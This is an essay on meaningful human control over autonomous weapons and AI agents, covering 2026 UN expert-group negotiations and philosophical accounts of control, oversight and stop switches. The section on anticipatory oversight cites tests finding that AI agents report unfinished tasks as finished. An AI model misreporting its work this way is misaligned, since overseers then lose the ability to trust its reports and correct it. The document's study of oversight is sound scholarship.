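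*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, reports that Pakistan distinguished human judgement from human control in September 2025. In Pakistan's terms, human judgement means answering the legal questions of whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have done what they feasibly can to reduce it. Human control is the power to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. It also includes setting the weapon's area, duration and target characteristics. On these definitions, the quality of a limit depends on the judgement made before setting it.

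In den Bosch told the group that several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". He proposed a package that would change this wording and add a second sentence to make clear that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly, provided they have determined from the anticipated effects that the use will be lawful.

The United States welcomed the new order. American diplomats said the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that armed forces had for decades built automated measures of control into weapons to put human judgements into effect. They saw control and judgement as parts of obeying the law, and did not want either to become a separate legal standard. They also disliked the condition in the chair's second sentence. In their view, the law requires people to make certain judgements in good faith on the information they have,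 but does not require a specific finding that each use is lawful, and such a finding is not always practical.

Turkey made much the same legal argument. It supported human control as a policy but argued that customary law does not require it, because a customary rule needs both consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law requires that practice. Turkey also wanted the text to repeat that constant direct control was unnecessary. Russia objected to making predicted effects a test of proper control and asked who would later decide whether the prediction had been correct.

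The critics thought the new order was backwards. Austria said that a person has to judge a situation before deciding what control it needs, and may have to repeat both steps. Egypt warned that a weapon might pass as lawful "on the basis of technical control mechanisms alone", with human judgement reduced to an afterthought. Portugal thought the phrase might allow control with no human in the loop. Sweden saw even the older wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as a compromise by many states that had first asked for meaningful human control.

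Ireland conceded the word order but tried to keep the substance. Its proposal accepted "control and human judgement" and indirect control, but added that people must keep the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will be lawful, and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its diplomats explained that the gap between the human judgement and the use of force widens the longer a weapon runs. Germany liked most of this but wanted to cut the reference to the whole operation, which might seem to require constant oversight. South Korea said it needed more time to understand the new concepts.

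The Americans are right that automatic devices can carry out human decisions. A timer that disarms a mine after a week carries out the decision of the person who set it. But the timer runs the same way whether or not a week was a sensible choice, and the critics feared a text under which having a timer would be enough. Switzerland stated the better test, that human judgement must have a practical effect on how the weapon operates. A text with the words in either order could meet that test, as long as it required both the judgement and the means of acting on it.

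### What the final report left out

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026, with the wording "control and human judgement" in that order. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said when presenting it a week later that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. The report also contains practical measures, rules on responsibility, and a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

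Paragraph 36 appears to contain the practical measures that were in paragraph 38 before the chair shortened the text. Just before adoption, Turkey recorded its understanding that sub-paragraph (d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. It added that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. Turkey's reading of paragraph 36 is close to the view that limits set in advance are enough.

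한겨레21 compared the texts and found that the report lacks several of the June draft's safeguards. The objections and replies below come from that article and from the final week's debates, including the 2 September session, which the United Nations (2026) transcribed.

| Provision in the June draft | Objections | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Israel: the law asks for a reasonable estimate of harm, not foresight of the weapon's effects. United States: another provision already covers this | Austria: it reflects existing law, and no state had questioned it before |
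| A limit on the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself | Czechia: a weapon may face many incoming threats at once. Turkey: the number means little when several platforms work together | Egypt: it was one of the few safeguards that anyone could count and verify |
| Human approval before a weapon substantially changes its targets or mission parameters | Turkey: a jammed weapon must still be able to defend itself and finish its mission | Germany: a person should approve such changes whenever they happen |
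| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Russia, India and Israel: some of the terms are unclear | Italy: traceability and explainability help people find bias and prevent unintended attacks |
| Legal review of later changes to a weapon's targeting functions | Some states: the review of new weapons already covers this | Ukraine: changes to existing weapons need their own safeguard |
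| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Ukraine: it is unclear whether this is an absolute ban | Cuba: most states in the room supported it |

Another limit, which confined weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, had been removed earlier. It was in the December 2025 text, but by 1 September Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, was expressing regret at its removal. The ICRC (2026) had asked states for a similar limit in August.

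Some of the deletions came very late. On 3 September, Peru and Chile still spoke of predictability, reliability and traceability as part of the draft, and Chile complained only that explainability had been removed (United Nations, 2026). By the following night, the draft contained none of the four terms. Austria later said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

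The first deletion in the table matters most for control by limits, because the deleted text made foresight a condition of using a weapon. Israel argued that unexpected things happen often in battle, so the law cannot demand that attackers foresee a weapon's effects. Unexpected things do happen often, but that seems to be a reason to require foresight. If nobody can foresee what a weapon will do in a certain place, nobody can set sensible limits for it there, and a commander who relies on limits has no control over it.

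The practical loss may be smaller than it appears from the table. The ordinary laws of war still apply, and the United States reasonably argued that the provisions overlapped. Germany and South Korea supported dropping the limit on the number of engagements because they thought restrictions on the scale of an operation would cover it. But the group existed to explain how general rules apply to a new kind of weapon, and a text that mainly refers back to those rules explains less, as Ireland had warned.

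### The November conference

The report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 20 November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not show all the progress states had made but was still enough to start negotiating. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

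The treaty has 128 parties, and Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to American and Russian opposition. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the conference decided on 20 November that the experts would continue drafting until 2028 and would recommend whether the result should be binding.

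At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that human control was important but that each state should choose its forms and methods. Austria had said that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing. So for at least two more years, the limits on an autonomous weapon will depend largely on the state that uses it and how that state interprets existing law.

### What nobody thought of beforehand

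The main objection to this view is that limits control only what their author foresaw. Suppose engineers train a weapon to recognise fighters carrying rifles. As 한겨레21 points out, the weapon may instead have learned to recognise people holding something long and thin, which includes civilians with umbrellas or crutches. A commander who restricts the weapon to armed fighters would then wrongly believe that she has protected everyone else, and she would probably find out only after it had attacked someone she meant to protect.

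Adding more restrictions of the same sort will not help much, since the weapon applies each of them with the same faulty recognition. Limits on area, duration and number of attacks, by contrast, hold even when the weapon misidentifies a target. A weapon that can attack at most three times can make at most three wrongful attacks, whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. Without a cap it might make forty, and a software fault could well repeat every time.

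This is why a limit on the number of engagements deserved a better defence than it got. Czechia's example of many incoming threats is a good reason to set a high limit for a ship's missile defences, where the targets are objects and the alternative is being hit, but a poor reason to set no limit for a weapon that searches for vehicles on a road. Italy worried that a cap would not be an effective control and might lead to more weapons, since an army could launch more of them. That could happen, but each launch would need a new human decision, which is much of what the critics wanted.

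Limits also go out of date. A commander can respond by keeping the mission short or by staying able to recall the weapon, and the less she can do of one, the more she needs of the other. In the case of jamming, which Turkey raised, a weapon that has lost contact may well need to navigate and defend itself, but its commander can no longer correct it, often just when the battle is changing fastest. She therefore has more reason to make it stop early than to let it adjust its own mission. India pointed out that it may not be possible to deactivate every weapon in time, but this depends on the weapon's design, which an army can consider when deciding what to buy.

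Even under a strict cap, all three permitted attacks could hit civilians. The commander would have limited the harm without ever considering the people who died. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad a single mistake is and whether anyone can correct it. Limits work best where a system makes many small, reversible decisions, because whoever sets the limits can adjust them after seeing the mistakes. In war, the first unforeseen mistake may be a massacre, so people need to do most of the learning beforehand, in tests.

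Payments are a much easier case. Suppose the reviewer caps each payment at £10,000. A dishonest supplier on the approved list finds out and splits a false claim into 50 invoices of £9,900, all within the limit, and the company loses £495,000 in a day. If she had also capped each supplier at £20,000 a day, the agent would have stopped after two invoices and the company would have lost £19,800, even though nobody had foreseen the trick. But the daily cap will sometimes stop payments to honest suppliers too. If it holds 200 payments a day, she has 2.4 minutes to check each one in an eight-hour day, and she may start raising the cap to keep up.

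## The view that control means the system responds to human reasons

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a philosophical account on which people control a system when its behaviour fits their reasons and the facts, and would change if either changed. The account also requires at least one person to understand the system and realise that others may hold them responsible for it, but nobody has to watch it while it works. A cap on payments, by contrast, treats honest and dishonest suppliers alike because it ignores why a payment might be wrong.

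Researchers have applied the account well beyond weapons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists applications to surgical robots, diagnostic software, smart homes, self-driving cars and military drones. Researchers have also derived four design properties and several driving measures from the account.

### A theory about people

The account starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that a responsible person has *guidance control*. A person has this control when the action comes from their own decision-making process, which Fischer and Ravizza call a mechanism, and that process responds to reasons.

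An agoraphobic man who sees a stranger collapse in the street may know that he should help but be too afraid to leave the house. He recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it, so he lacks guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them, however, and do not require people to act on every reason they recognise. A woman who knows exactly why she should not read her sister's letters, and reads them anyway, is still responsible.

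The process must also be the person's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing that her choices affect the world and that other people may react to her because of those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but those reasons are someone else's.

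The theory is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. For a compatibilist, responsibility depends on how the decision-making process works, and a machine could be part of that process. If responsibility depended instead on a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a machine might destroy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. This is a big step, because the original theory was about one mind, and an autonomous weapon may involve hundreds of designers, buyers and officers. Their two conditions, tracking and tracing, adapt guidance control to such a group.

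### Tracking

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose you watch Roger Federer come within a point of beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon, and you switch off, sure that he has won. In fact, rain had stopped play while you were making coffee, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play then resumes and he wins this year's final too. Your belief is true and well grounded, but you did not know that he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

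A targeting system should respond to the facts in the same way, reporting children at the target if and only if there are any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that it must respond to the reasons of the people who use it. If the supposed children turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and what the system does should change with them. They write that a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices stand between a person and the final effect.

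A good record does not prove that a system responds to human reasons. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In one story from the Falklands War, a British ship's defences took an incoming Exocet for a friendly missile because an ally made that type. Argentina had fired it, but the defences responded to the type of missile and not to who had launched it, which was what the commanders cared about.

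Tracking does not have to be perfect, and a probabilistic system can still be under meaningful human control. How reliably a system must track human reasons depends on its purpose. A care robot should respond more readily to patients' signs of distress than a shop robot should to customers'. People can also improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a separate lane.

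### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits somebody, but we still hold him responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace the crash to that person instead. Philosophers call this tracing, and they usually use it to link a person's conduct to an earlier choice by the same person.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of tracing responsibility back to earlier actions so that it covers many people. Aircraft carry systems that steer them away from a collision, and in a split-second emergency the pilot normally lets the system act. He is responsible mainly for what he did before take-off, when he should have checked, or had others check, that the aircraft would let him do what he ought to do. Responsibility for a collision may trace back to him if he skipped the check, or to the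 engineers if he did everything right and they did not. Designers therefore owe users a system they can check.

The condition requires a system's actions to be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or works with it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be able to understand that others may have "legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of those effects.

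People can easily fail the tracing condition without bad intentions. The programmers of a weapon may know its weaknesses but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders may accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Each group has only half of what tracing requires, so nobody satisfies it. Naming a responsible officer in the regulations would not help unless she could learn what she needs to know. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed six things a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators were trained.

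For the same reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven only partly accept the argument that an army controls its weapons if it follows NATO's targeting procedures. They agree that control doesn't require a person to decide just before each attack. But they doubt that current procedures give commanders enough understanding, and they think the weapons of the time would fail the tracking condition on an open battlefield.

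The "at least one person" requirement is easy to meet in a large organisation. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the two conditions to scientific research, also requires only that some of the people involved meet them. A junior engineer could understand a system completely and expect people to blame her for it, but have no say in how anyone uses it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the conditions to software that writes code, recommends assigning responsibility only to people who have an effective way to intervene, and the account needs something like that addition.

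### The payments agent under the two conditions

The company whose AI agent makes 2,000 payments a day could find itself in any of four positions.

| | One person understands the agent and accepts responsibility (tracing met) | No one person does both (tracing unmet) |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent follows the company's reasons and the facts (tracking met)** | Nobody watches the payments. The agent holds invoices that are probably false, and the finance director knows its limits and answers for it. | The agent works just as well, but the engineer who understood it has left, and the finance director thinks that the software firm answers for its mistakes. |
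| **The agent follows something else (tracking unmet)** | The agent trusts any invoice with a familiar layout. The reviewer knows this, accepts responsibility and looks at every payment. | The agent trusts familiar layouts and nobody has noticed. The reviewer relies on the software, and the software firm relies on her. |

Only the company at the top left has meaningful control, although it has no operator. Its agent would hold a payment if a supplier's bank details changed suspiciously, and would stop holding such payments if the company found a better way to confirm the details. The finance director is not present when the agent pays, but it acts on the reasons she would act on, and she knows where it might fail.

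In the bottom-left case, the reviewer is attentive and honest, but the company still lacks control. She has 14.4 seconds for each payment, which is too little to catch the errors of an agent that looks at the wrong thing. If she could catch them, the agent and the reviewer together would track the company's reasons, because the account applies to the whole arrangement and not only the software. She could also stop the agent, and perhaps she should. Until she does, the company has no good way to get its payments right, even though someone can fairly be held responsible for them.

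The company at the top right makes correct payments, so it may not notice any problem for years. But it has nobody who would foresee one. If the company starts buying from a country whose invoices look different, nobody will know whether the agent can read them.

Control does not guarantee good conduct either. Suppose the finance director tells the agent to pay small firms as late as possible because they cannot afford to sue, and she understands exactly what the delay will do to them. Both conditions for control are met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach the same conclusion about a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. The weapon does not respond to the law, but it does respond to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and she is plainly to blame.

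### Between thin and thick control

The account falls between thin and thick control, somewhat nearer to thick. It requires the system to respond to what people value and somebody to understand the system, so limits, a stop switch and a responsible person are not enough. The person who understands the system has to know what the agent can do, but not why it made a particular payment, and nobody has to judge the payment. A company can therefore have thick control over its agent as a whole but, at best, thin control over each decision.

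Neither condition includes a stop switch. A system that tracked human reasons perfectly might not need one, because it would stop whenever people had good reason to stop it. People need a switch most when a system no longer tracks their reasons, so the switch has to work without the system's cooperation. Thin control is therefore a useful safeguard, even for those who think it is not enough.

### Braking now and getting home safely

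The tracking condition leaves open which reasons count. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arranged reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what a system does. *Proximal* reasons are simple and usually immediate, such as a driver's intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and usually further away in time, such as her plan to get home safely. Traffic laws and social norms are even more distal.

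Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the scale to explain the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on autopilot. The car was quite responsive to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked. But it could not act on his broader aim of arriving alive. It did not recognise the truck in its path, and it had no plan for a driver who ignored its warnings, such as slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. They concluded that more automation can mean more human control if it makes a car respond better to what people want overall. Anyone who measures control by how often a person acts would have to reject this conclusion.

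They also suggested that the car should follow a simple rule and act on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, which Kozlovski retells, Lucy wants to drive herself home, and the car lets her. When she doesn't notice an obstruction in the road, the car takes over and avoids it, because hitting it would defeat her plan to get home safely.

The rule works for Lucy because her more distal reason is also the more important one, which is not always the case. If she planned to be home by eight and now wants to brake for a hedgehog, the plan is the more distal reason, and on a strict reading of the rule the car should drive on. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered the rule only as one possible policy and noted that others could give drivers more freedom. But any such policy requires a judgement about how important each reason is, and a reason's distance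 from the action does not show that.

### When people's reasons conflict

The second driver in their example, John, is relaxing while his car drives on autopilot and comes to the same accident. He knows he ought to stop and help but would rather go home, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest. It is following the legal duty to rescue, which counts as more distal than John's wish to go home.

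This is human control in a sense, but the lawmakers are in control, not John. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, so a system may ignore its operator if it follows the relevant reasons of designers or lawmakers. They think a car should obey all traffic rules and some unwritten customs of the road, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar reading of them. They concede that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question, so people who agree on the definition may still disagree about whether a system meets it.

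The account doesn't settle whose reasons count, which seriously limits its use as a test. Suppose a supplier needs its money on Friday to pay wages, but the company would rather pay at the end of the month. An agent that pays at the end of the month is under control if only the company's reasons count, but it may not be if the supplier's count too. A company could therefore make the test easier to pass by declaring its suppliers' reasons irrelevant. The account at least makes clear that the disagreement is about whose reasons count, which a phrase like "human in the loop" does not.

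### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out in 2022 that "reason" can mean two things. A *motivating* reason is what moves somebody to act, while a *normative* reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of acting. The two can differ when people are mistaken. Suppose the reviewer wants to pay an old supplier promptly and does not know that a thief has taken over its email account and changed its bank details. Her wish to pay promptly is a motivating reason to send the money, but the fraud gives her a normative reason to hold it.

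Veluwenkamp argued that systems should track normative reasons, basing his argument on guidance control. An addict acts on a motive every time he takes the drug, but he lacks the ability to respond to good reasons for stopping. If control over oneself means responding to good reasons, then control through a machine should mean the same. The example of the thief's email supports his view, since the reviewer herself would want the agent to act on the facts and not on her mistake.

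Kozlovski points out a difficulty with requiring a system to track normative reasons. A car might rightly refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed when its owner wants revenge. But suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. His decision is terrible, yet it is far from clear that the car should refuse. A machine that always did the right thing and ignored everything anybody told it would track normative reasons perfectly, but few people would say it was under human control.

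The two readings also seem to disagree about a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon. The weapon follows her actual reasons but not the good reasons against attacking. Veluwenkamp's reading makes better sense of calling the reasons "moral", while the other makes better sense of calling the relation "control". A workable version probably needs some of each. The system should correct people's factual mistakes, as with the thief, but should not replace their aims with better ones unless someone has ruled those aims out and had the authority to do so.

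Veluwenkamp also noted that, under classical utilitarianism, everyone has a reason to do whatever would make the world better. An agent that tracked such a reason would be tracking the engineer's, the finance director's and the reviewer's reason at once, so tracking could not show which of them was responsible. He thought it best to determine responsibility by tracing alone.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the reasons an AI agent should track belong to people in particular roles. For example, a supervisor has a duty to her students because she is their supervisor, even if everybody has some reason to want students taught well, so an agent that tracks this duty is tracking her reason. They accept that this limits the account to cases in which somebody holds such a role. It works for a company with a finance director, but less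 well for free software that thousands of strangers have modified and nobody is in charge of.

### When reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski argues that the reasons, once weighed, often do not favour one course of action, though tracking seems to assume that they do. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better than the other, but they need not be equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law ought to settle the matter, and for many people it would not. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*.

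The same thing happens when lives are at stake. An officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages could negotiate with them or have them shot, and past commanders have done both. A program could give each consideration a number and calculate the best response. But justice and deterrence have no common unit, so somebody would have to invent the numbers, however much data or computing power the program had.

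Kozlovski considers three ways of specifying which reasons a system should track and finds that none solves the problem. The first is to track only normative reasons, but those are often the reasons that fail to settle the choice. The second is to draw a moral boundary around the system's task, for instance by telling a car not to judge its passengers' destinations. This resolves the gambler's case but leaves hard choices inside the boundary. The third is to use the scale of proximal and distal reasons, but he argues that scoring each reason would again require a unit that may not exist. This objection may be unfair, since the scale only has to put reasons in order. But an order does not help when two reasons are at the same distance, as when two small firms both need the last £10,000 the company can pay today.

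His argument does not refute the tracking condition, because the condition doesn't require a single best answer. A system could still avoid every option that the reasons rule out, and change course when a new fact breaks the deadlock. Until then, however, reasons no longer guide what it does. Designers might choose a more precise standard in advance, though that choice would be partly arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that a person can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason for it, which suggests that a person, rather than the system, should make the choice. Some theorists would have the system make no recommendation in such cases but, as Kozlovski warns, that could make it nearly useless if deadlocks are common. They are probably rare among supplier payments, most of which are either due or not due, and much more common in hiring or sentencing.

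Deadlocks also make tracing harder. Suppose software recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, citing A's age, although other considerations favour B. The doctor can see that the reason is not obviously bad, which may be enough to decide whether anyone deserves blame. But she cannot justify the choice to B's family, because she does not know why age outweighed the rest. Kozlovski makes the same point with a meal planner that picks a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy, which is a reason to eat a banana but not to prefer it to a pear. To answer for the organ recommendation, the doctor needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in.

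### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues apply the account to AI agents. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent answers her mail, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She gains little from the agent if she approves every item, but if she only reviews the totals later, the harm may already have happened.

In their example, each of the agent's refusals is reasonable, because the time is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask for meetings at short notice. The professor cares about supervising students, and no single refusal would have shown her that the agent was neglecting them. The agent responds well to proximal reasons, such as a scheduling conflict, but badly to her distal reason, which is to supervise her students.

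Their remedy is a *normative agenda*, a document in which the person in charge sets out her reasons before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which for the payments agent might look like this:

- **Purposes:** pay valid invoices on time, and put accuracy before early-payment discounts.
- **Boundaries:** never pay an account that nobody has confirmed.
- **Considerations:** small firms may need the money for wages.
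- **Triggers for handing over to a person:** an unusual amount, a new kind of invoice, or a pattern that is drifting.

The agent then works within the agenda, and the reviewer compares what it did with what she wrote. After a week she might find that it pays large suppliers early to earn discounts and small ones on the last permitted day. Every payment was on time, but she had never said how much it mattered to her that suppliers be treated alike. She changes the agenda and the agent starts again. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral, because each round should make the agenda clearer.

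The agenda goes further than setting limits in advance because it also includes the reason for each limit, which the agent can use in cases nobody foresaw. With an agenda, people do most of their work before and after the agent acts, though the triggers can still bring a person in at any time. The agenda also makes the idea of distal reasons practical. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explained why a car should respond to a driver's plans, but an office agent needs some way to learn the plans of the people it works for. A human assistant picks up much of this from colleagues and training, and a manager can ask whether the assistant understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think an agent's assurance in conversation is much weaker evidence that it understands, so people have to write their reasons down.

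The approach requires software that can represent reasons that allow exceptions, without reducing them to a flat list of rules. People must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, which they could not do if the record were a million machine-readable justifications. Changes must also take effect before the next review. Since an agent may not follow the agenda, Baum and colleagues add outside barriers, such as restricted access to tools, that work regardless of what the agent is disposed to do. These barriers supply the thin control that the two original conditions leave out.

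They also propose that the person in charge must explain any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She does not have to accept blame for it. This gives the neglected student someone to ask for an explanation, though whether it closes the responsibility gap is part of a wider dispute.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that writing agendas and reading records takes time that employers may not allow, and that both can become paperwork that only looks like control. They consider only cases where one person is in charge, so they do not settle whose reasons should prevail when several people share an agent. They also cite tests of working agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as finished. A reviewer who relied on such reports would be comparing her agenda with a false account of what the agent did, so she needs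 records that the agent does not write itself.

They conclude that current systems do not seem to meet their conditions in any demanding sense, and that organisations should therefore delay high-risk uses of agents until the systems do. An agent's good results so far would not be enough to show that it meets the conditions, just as perfect scores on photographs of wolves did not show that the classifier could recognise a wolf.

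## The view that control means steering outcomes, even with systems more capable than people

A reviewer can check an agent's record against her own reasons only if she can follow the record, and she may not be able to follow the work of a much more capable system. On another view, she might still be in control, because people have control when they can decide what they want and reliably bring it about, even if they don't direct or understand everything the machine does along the way.

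In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) develop this view in detail. They object that writers who warn about losing control of AI seldom define control, and usually mean the power to constrain the machine. Chin and colleagues start instead from what people want to be able to do, such as eat well and keep their friends. On their account, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if litigants swamp the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may no longer be able to decide cases reliably.

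### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues say that people are in control if they can choose plausible goals and reliably reach them. A goal does not count if it is a "foregone conclusion" that would come about without anybody doing anything, so nobody controls the sunrise. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because she could not have won reliably. A person, a company or a loose group such as the world's mathematicians can set the goals, and the means of reaching them can be as simple as a thermostat or as complicated as a government.

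Control in this sense always belongs to particular people and concerns particular goals. A delivery company controls whether the parcels arrive, but not how its driver takes a bend. A traveller stuck in traffic can no longer control whether she catches her flight, but she can still save her holiday if she is willing to book a later one. Control therefore includes the ability to change goals.

On this view, the company that pays its suppliers through an AI agent needs four things. It must be able to set sensible goals and change them. It needs a *control loop*, in which somebody or something senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and looks again. It needs *requisite variety*, meaning enough different responses for the problems it may face. It also needs *goal alignment*, meaning that the agent, the reviewer and the finance department pursue goals that serve the company's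 goals, at least where their work overlaps.

Chin and colleagues' definition lets whoever sets a goal decide what counts as plausible and reliable. That suits an engineer who needs a machine to run 95% of the time, but its weakness is that people can gain control by aiming for less. A company that changes its goal from paying suppliers within a month to paying them within a year has more control under this definition.

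### Sixteen disturbances and two responses

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

Suppose a cold night can lower the temperature of a room by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 15, which makes 16 possible disturbances. The heater can either stay off or add exactly 8 degrees. The best plan is to leave it off when the drop is 7 degrees or less and turn it on otherwise. The room then ends up between 0 and 7 degrees below its target, so eight outcomes remain.

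No plan can do better with only two settings. They have to cover 16 disturbances, so at least one setting must cover eight or more. Those nights are not equally cold, and the heater does the same thing on each, so the room ends at eight or more different temperatures. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Keeping the room exactly at its target every night would take 16 settings. Four settings could be enough if four different temperatures were acceptable.

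Meeting the law is necessary for control but not sufficient. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a thermostat's sixteen settings are no help if it checks the temperature once a year. Ashby and Roger Conant argued in 1970 that the controller must also have a good enough model of what it is trying to control.

The sum also assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. In a well-insulated house, the indoor temperature ends up about the same on many cold nights, so a poor heater may be enough. Limits set in advance, such as a cap on each supplier's daily payments, have some of the same effect as insulation.

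### An overseer who can only allow or stop

Suppose an invoice can have 16 kinds of problem, such as duplication, a wrong currency or changed bank details, and each needs its own remedy. A reviewer who can only allow or stop payments cannot apply any of them. If she allows the payments, they go wrong in 16 different ways, and if she stops them, nobody is paid, whatever the problem.

Stopping is thus an exception to the sum about the heater, and a stop switch is more useful than we would expect from that sum. With one response, the reviewer can replace many possible outcomes, including some that nobody has thought of, with a single known one. But it is not the outcome the company wants. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, she controls the goal of keeping the company's money from fraudsters, but not the goal of paying every honest supplier on time.

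Stopping a system does not always lead to a single outcome either. An agent that halts before making a payment leaves the money where it was, but a surgical robot that halts mid-operation leaves the patient with an open wound, and how bad that is depends on when it halts. A stop switch works best where the system has a safe state to return to, and software that balances a power grid may not have one.

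The reviewer has more possible responses if she can decide on each payment separately. Four allow-or-stop decisions give 16 combinations, and 2,000 give more than she could ever use. Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic* variety, what a system can do, from *effective* variety, what it will actually do. With 14.4 seconds per payment, the reviewer has enormous intrinsic variety but very little effective variety, because she has no time to find out which payments she should stop.

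### What delegation changes

The company can let the agent supply the missing responses. The agent could ask a supplier for a missing order number, convert the currency or cancel a duplicate, and most of the 16 kinds of trouble would then end in a correct payment. The reviewer does less, but the company has more control over what it cares about. Chin and colleagues compare this arrangement to a shepherd who moves a flock with the help of a dog and does not direct each sheep. They also cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who uses the term *control paradox* for the idea that people may have to give up control of details to keep control of larger aims.

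The agent's extra responses help only if it uses them for the company's goals. An agent that can fix an invoice in 16 ways can also do things the company would never have allowed. The company can forbid some of them, but every prohibition removes a response the agent may later need. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, and point out that employers face it with their staff. A delivery company, for example, rarely gives its drivers unlimited discretion, but they need enough to get round a closed road.

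Two cases they discuss show how each side of the trade-off can go wrong. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for people. Klarna sharply slowed its hiring. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. The assistant had plenty of capacity for common questions but too few responses for rare ones, a weakness that an average does not reveal.

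Alignment failed at Starbucks in South Korea in May 2026, when the company promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people took the promotion's slogan as mockery of the country's democracy movement, and the chief executive lost his job over it. According to the company's internal investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan, and it supplied a catchy one. Nobody had told the tool to avoid embarrassing the company, because a human copywriter would not have needed that instruction.

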